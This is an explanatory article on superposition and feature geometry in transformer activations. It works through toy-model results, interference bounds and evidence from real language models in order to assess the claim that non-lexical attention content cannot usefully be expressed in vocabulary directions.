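# Superposition in transformer activations, and whether non-lexical content can be expressed in the vocabulary

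## What are features, units and vocabulary directions?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute on them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. According to one widely held hypothesis, superposition, a network stores more properties of its input than an activation has dimensions by giving those properties overlapping directions. If so, a single number inside the model can respond to several unrelated properties, and much of what an activation represents need not correspond to any particular word.

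In *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, describes transformers whose internal numbers have a readable meaning by design. He argues that the content attention moves around is "dense and non-lexical", so "forcing it into the vocabulary basis is actively harmful". "Dense", "forcing" and "basis" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and whether the claim can be tested depends on which meanings one chooses. Distinguishing them requires a basic understanding of how a transformer works.

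### One token's path through a transformer

OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, activations 768 numbers long and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The models that Oskin (2026) trains in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* have the same depth and width. The example here follows the last "the" in "It was the best of times, it was the" through a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions.

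The embedding matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For the token "the", the model looks up its vector and adds another that encodes the token's position. This sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each later component reads from through a linear map and adds its result back into. The stream at any depth is therefore this initial sum plus the vectors that components have added since, which are called their writes. A component can erase an earlier write only by adding its negative.

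Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. In this model a layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel, and each of them does three things:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{write}_i = W_O r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the value $v_j$ is a list of 64 numbers that the head computes from it. The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, which the head computes by comparing a "query" vector from $i$ with a "key" vector from $j$. The output projection $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of the values, which is still 64 numbers, back into a vector of 768. At our final "the", some head might put most of its weight on "best" and bring over whatever the value there contains. A plot of $A$ shows only where the head attends, whereas Oskin's claim is about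 what the head moves.

The feed-forward layer comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. Each of the 3,072 neurons has a set of input weights and a fixed output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

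After twelve layers the unembedding matrix produces the prediction. It has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and the dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. "Worst" ought to score well here. (The model also rescales the stream before each read, an operation called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues absorb all of it but one scaling factor into the neighbouring weights, and it can stay out of sight in what follows.)

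Each row of the unembedding is a token's output direction, and adding it to the final vector raises that token's score. The embedding also gives each token an input direction. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that the Pythia models, which are popular in this research, use two separate matrices, so "token direction" is ambiguous for them. Below, the term means the output direction unless stated otherwise.

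### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that a quotation is still open. Nobody has a much stricter definition that others accept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three candidates and decline to commit to any of them. What they do propose is a picture of how features sit in an activation. If features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is

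$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \cdots$$

where each $W_i$ is a fixed vector, the feature's direction. The stock example comes from word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It may take a great deal of nonlinear computation to work out from a text whether a feature is present. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

This is the linear representation hypothesis, and the evidence for it depends on how strongly it is stated. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong form, on which every feature is a single direction. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, on which some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it. They also describe a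 study in which researchers fitted linear classifiers to the activations of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The model did represent the board linearly, so a negative result may only mean that researchers tested for the wrong feature.

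The circle of weekdays may still be consistent with features being linear. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear object. They also distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction with which it reads one. Both are lists of 768 numbers, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a network writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Reading with (1, 0) returns the strength of the first feature plus 0.6 times the strength of the second. To recover the first alone, the network must read with (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of zero with (0.6, 0.8). The best direction for reading a feature can therefore be quite different from the direction along which the network writes it.

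### Units, and when a coordinate means anything

A unit is one coordinate that a researcher can read on its own. The usual example is a feed-forward neuron. Other examples are the channels of an attention value and the latents of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the difference with toy codes for coloured shapes. One code has a monosemantic neuron for green and another for square. In another code, four neurons represent all the coloured shapes by their on-off patterns, much as four bits represent sixteen numbers, and each neuron fires for a mix of shapes and colours.

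A single neuron's coordinate can mean something on its own because the nonlinearity treats the axes differently from every other direction. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network therefore cannot replace its neurons with rotated mixtures of them and still compute the same function. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

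Nothing like this acts on the residual stream. We can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation $R^\top$. The stream then holds $Rx$ instead of $x$, but a matrix $W$ that reads from it still contributes the same result, because $WR^\top Rx = Wx$. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model whose normalisation step they had first made independent of the axes. The loss changed by much less than it varies between two training runs with different random seeds.

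The architecture gives coordinate 412 of the stream no special meaning, but training can still make individual coordinates behave differently from other directions. In a 200-million-parameter model, the same researchers found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

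An ordinary attention value, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Multiplying any invertible matrix $M$ into $W_V$ and $M^{-1}$ into $W_O$ can change all 64 value channels without changing what the head writes, so what channel 17 detects depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Oskin passes the value through a sigmoid, which maps each channel to a number between 0 and 1. After the sigmoid, $M^{-1}$ no longer cancels a general $M$, so the value has a privileged basis and its channels are units that one can sensibly try to name.

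A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GELU concentrates meaning in individual neurons to some degree but still leaves some polysemantic. A polysemantic coordinate doesn't prove superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. If two features that each lie along their own axis of a plane are rotated by 45 degrees, each axis responds to both, even though there are still only two features in two dimensions.

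### Too many tokens for a basis

The set of token directions is not a basis in the mathematical sense, although it is commonly called the "vocabulary basis". The unembedding has 50,257 vectors, while a basis of a 768-dimensional space has exactly 768 and gives every point one set of coordinates.

The consequences are easiest to see in a plane with three tokens. Let "cat" point along (1, 0), "blue" along (0, 1) and "Tuesday" along (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is then two parts "cat" and one part "blue". It is also "cat" plus "Tuesday", or two parts "Tuesday" minus "blue". In fact any number $s$ gives a valid recipe:

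$$(2,1) = (2-s)\,\text{cat} + (1-s)\,\text{blue} + s\,\text{Tuesday}$$

If three vectors span a plane, writing another vector in that plane as a combination of them leaves one coefficient free. In a model with 768-dimensional activations and 50,257 tokens, writing an activation as a combination of token directions means solving 768 equations for 50,257 unknown coefficients. If the token directions span the space, every activation has a solution, and the solutions have 50,257 − 768 = 49,489 free dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the same problem for a related set of vectors, one per token at each layer. These vectors are overcomplete, so an activation has no unique decomposition into them.

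*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Small's final activations, over 10,000 queries, occupied only 757 directions at the default numerical precision. At higher precision they used all 768, about a dozen of them very weakly. These figures describe the activations, not the vocabulary directions. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that the embeddings and unembeddings of large models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The vocabulary directions may therefore span the space in the strict sense while covering parts of it thinly. Expressing an activation that points into a thinly covered part would require large coefficients that mostly cancel one another.

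### What "forcing" could mean

Forcing content into the vocabulary might only mean writing it as a combination of token directions. This is always possible if the token directions span the activation space, and it cannot harm the model because the activation's 768 numbers stay the same. But the resulting description is longer and hardly helps a reader, since it has so many free dimensions that one could choose almost any individual coefficient freely.

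Using only a few tokens limits which activations can be written exactly. Combinations of at most 25 token vectors reach only a collection of 25-dimensional slices of the space, and most activations lie outside all of them. *Verbalizable Representations* typically allows at most 25 vectors, with no negative coefficients, and the part of an activation that it can rebuild this way never accounts for more than 10% of the variance at any layer. Variance measures size, so this figure doesn't show whether the model needs the rest. An activation can also have more than one short combination. In the three-token plane, (2, 1) has two equally short combinations without negative coefficients, and they have different meanings.

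In the most demanding version, the tokens must name the content, so that a person who reads them learns what the feature is. "Cat" plus "Tuesday" may rebuild a vector perfectly without helping that person understand the feature. A clear concept can also lack a token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of the number twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. The model probably has a direction for twenty-two, but its vocabulary has no single entry for it. *VASAE* (2026) aims for both brevity and names. It trains a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary entry per vocabulary token and a penalty that pulls entries towards the token embeddings, though they can still end up elsewhere.

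Oskin's claim is trivially false if it is about arbitrary combinations. It is worth debating if "forcing" means using few tokens, or tokens that name the content.

### Two uses of "dense"

"Dense" can describe a feature that is active on many tokens. In a mostly English corpus, "this text is in English" is a dense feature because it holds at nearly every token, but a network could still store it on a single axis, as (0, 3, 0, 0). "Dense" can also describe a vector with many non-zero coordinates, though "distributed" is the clearer term for this. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might be active on one token in a million and lie along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has no zeros. A change of axes can turn this vector into (1, 0, 0, 0), but it doesn't change how often the feature is active.

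Oskin uses "dense" in both senses. He calls an ordinary head's value "a dense, unconstrained vector", which describes its coordinates, and he cites work showing that many genuine features are dense in the sense that they are active on many tokens. When he then calls value content dense, he appeals to both that work and superposition, but they support different claims. According to Elhage and colleagues, superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and it represents them along directions that are usually distributed across many coordinates. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect dense vectors but not dense features.

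## Why would a network store more features than it has dimensions?

When two features have overlapping directions, activity in one produces a false signal in the readout of the other, an effect called interference. A network could avoid interference by keeping all its feature directions at right angles, but 768 dimensions have room for only 768 such directions, so the network would have to leave out any further features. Whether the extra features are worth the interference depends mainly on how often features are active together. Two independent features that are each active on one token in a thousand are both active on about one token in a million, so letting them overlap does little harm.

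*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) tests this argument on networks small enough that part of the answer can be worked out by hand.

### The toy model

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability $p = 1 - S$, which is small when the feature is sparse. Each feature has an importance $I_i$, which sets how heavily errors in that feature count. The data are synthetic because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check the result against.

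The model squeezes the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the model uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it. The entries of $W^\top W$ are the dot products $W_i \cdot W_j$. Those on the diagonal give the strength with which each feature comes back, and the others give the interference between pairs. Training adjusts $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimise the squared error, weighted by importance:

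$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

For comparison, the researchers trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. With sparser features, it stored more than five, and the overlaps began among the less important ones. At the highest sparsity, every feature overlapped with others. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

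### Why the ReLU matters

Adapting an earlier result on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the linear model's loss as a sum of two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* splits a linear model's loss into two parts. The first, feature benefit, falls to zero for a feature whose direction has length 1, so storing more features reduces it. The second, interference, grows as feature directions overlap. With one dimension and two features of importance 1, the code $W = [1, 0]$ stores the first feature and ignores the second, for a loss of 1. The "antipodal" code $W = [1, -1]$ stores both in opposite directions. This removes the loss from ignoring a feature, but each feature now interferes fully with the other, for a total loss of 2. A linear model never achieves a lower loss by storing more features than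 it has dimensions.

With a ReLU the sums change. If exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss is

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

In the antipodal code with zero bias, when the first feature is active, $h$ is 1 and the two readouts are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, the correct value for the inactive feature. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. Positive interference, which comes from directions less than 90 degrees apart, does cause error, but a slightly negative bias can push small positive readouts below zero, so the ReLU sets them to 0 too.

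When both features are active, the interference subtracts from a real signal, so the ReLU can't remove it. Whether the network makes the features share a dimension or drops one depends on how often both are active.

### Two features in one dimension

The case of two equally important features and one dimension can be calculated in full. Each feature is active with probability $p$ and, when active, uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is $p/2$ and its mean square is $p/3$.

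Suppose the model keeps one feature and drops the other. It rebuilds the first perfectly, and the best it can do for the second is to output its mean through the bias. The expected squared error is then the variance of the dropped feature:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Now suppose it uses the antipodal code with zero bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, each wrong by 0.3. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the squared errors of the two outputs add up to 1/3 on average when both features are active. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

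The two costs are equal when $1/3 - p/4 = p/3$, that is, at $p = 4/7$, or about 57%.

| Code | Expected cost | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 4/7$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature, output the other's mean | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | 0.0160 | 0.109 | 0.083 |
| Antipodal, zero bias | $p^2/3$ | 0.0008 | 0.109 | 0.333 |

At $p = 0.05$ the features collide on one input in 400, and dropping one costs about 19 times as much as sharing. At $p = 1$ they collide on every input, and sharing costs four times as much as dropping. (The antipodal code does slightly better if the model also tunes its weights and biases, so 4/7 is the crossing point for these two exact codes and trained models may switch at a somewhat different value.)

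In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case without biases and found that frequent, important features can also end up with nearly the same direction, $W \approx [1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2}]$. The model then stores only their sum and outputs half of it for each. The loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for keeping one feature and outputting the mean of the other. Without a bias the model can't output that mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of $p/3$ and merging the two is better. Either way, the model doesn't represent two frequent features separately in one dimension.

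The crossing point changes when the features differ in importance. If one feature has importance 1 and the other a smaller importance $I$, the same algebra gives a crossing at $p = 4I/(2 + 5I)$. Sharing also damages the more important feature, so a feature with a tenth of its importance is worth storing only if both are active less than 16% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by varying the second feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10, and how often each feature was active, from 100% of the time down to 1%. They trained ten models at each setting and compared the results with the calculated losses. The trained and calculated maps both have three regions, in which the second feature is missing, shares the dimension or has it to itself. In the calculated map, the best code changes abruptly at the borders, where the loss curves of different codes cross. The researchers call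 this a phase change. A similar map for three features in two dimensions also had sharp borders.

### Fractions of a dimension

With more features there are many ways to share. To compare them, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature that the model doesn't store has 0.

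They then trained models with 400 features, all equally important and equally sparse, and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1 for a while, then fell to 1/2 and stayed there over a wide range of sparsity, where the model stored about 60 features in antipodal pairs. Individual features clustered at a few fractions of a dimension, each corresponding to a regular shape. Three features in a plane formed a triangle, with 2/3 of a dimension each, and five formed a pentagon, with 2/5 each. In three dimensions, four features formed a tetrahedron (3/4) and eight formed a square antiprism (3/8), which is a cube with one face twisted.

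These shapes resemble the solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. Features of equal importance "repel" because the model reconstructs them less accurately when they overlap. The models also split their space into small shapes at right angles to one another, so that each feature interfered with only a few others. With five features in three dimensions, for instance, three formed a triangle in a plane and the other two pointed in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis.

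*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that this geometry might be peculiar to the toy model. It expects real networks to show superposition and a mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but is much less certain about the shapes and how they form during training. Later theory suggests that the shapes matter less in large models. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model with 10,000 features. Treating the interference as random noise, without assuming any polygons, let them predict the model's loss and its number of stored features quite well.

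### How many directions fit

A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. If the overlap between each pair only has to stay below a small fixed limit, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Overlap can be measured by the cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

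So finding enough directions is easy, but interference adds up when many features are active. Suppose 25 other features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with the one we want to read by 0.036. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the total is around 0.18, which a bias can filter out. If all the signs agree, the total is 0.9, almost as large as a real signal.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove results of this kind for features that are either on or off. For suitably spread directions in $d$ dimensions, the toy model's readout identifies a random set of active features with high probability when the set's size is up to the order of $d/\log n$. If the readout has to work for every possible set, the limit is only of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. One of their examples stores 50 features in 25 dimensions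 and recovers a set of six active ones, although for directions spread in this way their theorem guarantees recovery of every set only up to size three.

They also give a small example of why sparsity is necessary. If red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then a dark red made of one third of full red, with no green or blue, has the same activation as a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the colours can be present, that activation can only represent the dark red.

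Sparsity also limits the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the number of features that $m$ dimensions can hold is at most of the order of

$$\frac{m}{p\,\log(1/p)}$$

Leaving out constants, this is about 7 features per dimension at $p = 0.05$ and about 145 at $p = 0.001$. For a given sparsity, doubling the width only doubles the capacity, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width.

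### Frequent features and rare ones

Real features differ in how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of this with five equally important features, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions when each is active 5% of the time. When they made one feature active more often, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it active less often, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs.

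Guo and colleagues found the same tendency at a larger scale. Their models stored the most frequent features first and added the rarest only as the width increased. Among the stored features, the more frequent ones also took up a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference.

The width a model needs to store every feature grows roughly as $E \log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Narrower models left some features out entirely, even when all the features were identical, but they always stored more features than they had dimensions. The number of stored features rose smoothly with width until the model stored all of them, unlike the sudden switches in the two-feature case.

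A feature that is almost never active therefore adds little to the loss whether it shares a dimension or is dropped. For features that are independent of one another, the toy model predicts that sparse ones share dimensions if the network stores them at all, while dense ones either get a dimension largely to themselves or are not stored. The loss from dropping a feature depends on its variance, so dropping a dense feature that hardly varies also adds little, because the bias can supply its usual value.

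This prediction makes it harder for Oskin to appeal to both superposition and dense features. If attention mostly moves dense features, then under the toy model those features should have directions that overlap fairly little with those of other features. The directions may still not correspond to any word, but crowding wouldn't explain why.

### Features that occur together

All of this assumes independent features, but in real text "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear together. In several small experiments on such correlations, Elhage and colleagues found that features which were always active together were usually stored at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. When a model stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the sets. If there were too few dimensions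 for this, correlated features lay side by side. With even fewer dimensions, or with features that were active more often, the model stored only the sum of each pair. Features that were never active together tended to become antipodal pairs, which share a dimension with the least interference because at most one of the two is active at a time.

Interference is still mostly harmful in these experiments. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also help. They trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features were therefore known, as in the earlier toy model, but their correlations came from real language.

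In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". This is useful because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. When all twelve months were present, their contributions almost cancelled, and "Christmas" did not wrongly appear in the output. Overlap mattered even more for words connected with the Beatles. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real passages that contained it. The model still needed the ReLU and a negative bias to suppress "Beatles" in similar passages where it did not occur.

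Prieto and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the weights. If a model relies on the ReLU to filter interference, every stored feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of features. If it instead uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing correlated data, it projects the data onto the $m$ patterns in which they vary most, and the sum is only $m$. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the projection, and so does a narrow model.

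They demonstrated the switch with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed the same circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. This helps reconcile the two sets of results, because a model with enough dimensions can separate correlated features or pair them off, whereas a model under strong compression does better to store what they have in common.

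The prediction about dense features needs qualifying, because frequent features can share dimensions if they vary together. A network may then use their overlap instead of filtering it out. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout. Prieto and colleagues still describe the frequent words as being in superposition, because their directions overlap.

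Correlations may also explain some of the circles that researchers find in language models, such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 Small. In the Wikipedia data, each month occurs most often with its neighbours, and the learned directions for the months also formed a circle. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face arrange the numbers in a circle too, but for a different reason, since no two numbers occurred together more often than others in Prieto and colleagues' data. The calculation requires the sine and cosine of an angle, and plotting those two values produces the circle.

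If correlations determine which features overlap, separately trained networks should have similar patterns of overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this by training ten models in each of several settings and correlating their patterns. The average correlation between models was 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs. Elhage and colleagues had considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, assuming that each network would group features at random. That test would fail under strong correlations, because the same mixture of seemingly unrelated features could appear in every network.

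### Neurons and computation

The toy model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates mean nothing. Elhage and colleagues gave it one by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were active at least half the time. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. Below about 4% activity, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

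Copying an input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, however, and the models tended to bypass the nonlinearity. The researchers therefore switched to a task that does require one, computing the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can do it for 20 features. The researchers gave a model with 40 neurons 100 features of decreasing importance. When the features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons handled several, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic, each helping to compute approximate absolute values for many features.

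At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic from its strongest activations alone, but its other features appear at lower activations.

Some neurons handled two features unevenly. In a simplified version of one such circuit, a neuron reads feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Each feature's own signal comes through at the right strength, because 2 × 1/2 and 1/2 × 2 both equal 1. But the interference is unequal, since $b$ disturbs the output for $a$ by only 1/4, while $a$ disturbs the output for $b$ by 4. When $a$ is active, another neuron subtracts enough from the output for $b$ to make the error negative, and the final ReLU removes it.

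For a different task, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can use far fewer neurons if pairs of features share them. The task is to detect, for every pair among $m$ on-off features, whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or about $m^2/2$ neurons. In the paper's network, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and responds when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair then shows whether both are on. Other features activate some of these neurons by accident, but if few features are on, the average stays close to the right answer. The number of neurons grows only as $m^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

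Hänni and colleagues also set a stricter standard for storing a feature than the original toy model, which needs only a small average error after a ReLU has cleaned up the readout. They require a linear readout to be nearly correct on every input, so that later layers can combine features without the errors growing too large. Their results hold for very large networks and on-or-off features, and they don't show that ordinary training finds such solutions. The savings from sharing are also limited. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) establishes the first lower bounds on the resources this kind of computation needs.

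## Do real language models use superposition?

Researchers can check a toy model for superposition because they chose its features themselves. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence for superposition in real models is indirect. This evidence makes superposition likely, especially in the early layers, but much of it also has other explanations.

The oldest evidence is polysemanticity, meaning that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that this isn't enough to demonstrate superposition. Polysemanticity is a local property that researchers can demonstrate by studying one neuron, whereas superposition is a global property, so they must show that there are more features than neurons. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one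 feature, but neurons can do that for other reasons too.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons may be polysemantic simply because the features are rotated off the neuron axes, even if the features are perpendicular to each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition that rules this case out. Features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can read each of them back to within a chosen error. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires finding more than one readable feature per dimension.

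Two features may also share a neuron by accident. As Shi and colleagues report, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations could keep them there. For example, if each of 1,000 features settled at random on one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 9,000 neurons would have no feature.

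Or the things a neuron responds to may only look unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of athletes in one sport. When they averaged the activations for each token, most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, but the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A researcher who sorted inputs by sport could easily have called that neuron polysemantic. Loose measures of polysemanticity add to the problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one class of text, and reports an overlap of over 60% in GPT-2 between the positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. Neurons that respond to films could account for much of this overlap.

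### Compound words in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition with sparse probes, linear classifiers limited to a few neurons. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their best evidence comes from 21 compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. For each compound, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from pairs containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

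Combining a few of these neurons removes most of the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other things. Summing their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. Compounds suit superposition because a token can complete only one at a time, so two compound features are never active together.

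The weights also suggest superposition. A network that detects many phrases with few neurons should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that a neuron stays off unless several of its inputs are active together. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to one broad context each, such as French text or code in the Go language. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The toy model also predicts a separate neuron for a frequent, important feature.

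Two objections apply to the compound-word results. First, a feature that takes three neurons to detect may be a combination of three simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a network could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football". Second, the features might just be rotated relative to the neurons. The researchers tested this by replacing the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and found that individual neurons predicted the compounds better than the mixtures did. The neuron axes are therefore meaningful, which makes a rotation alone a less likely explanation.

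The study doesn't provide a count of features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3 probably knows of more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and that the number of common phrases is also enormous. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of what a model knows, and a model may not use a separate feature for every name.

### Can sparse autoencoders supply the count?

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. If most of those latents are features of the network, then the network has several times more features than neurons.

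However, the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder can split one feature across several latents or combine several features in one latent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that both can happen even in small dictionaries when features often occur together.

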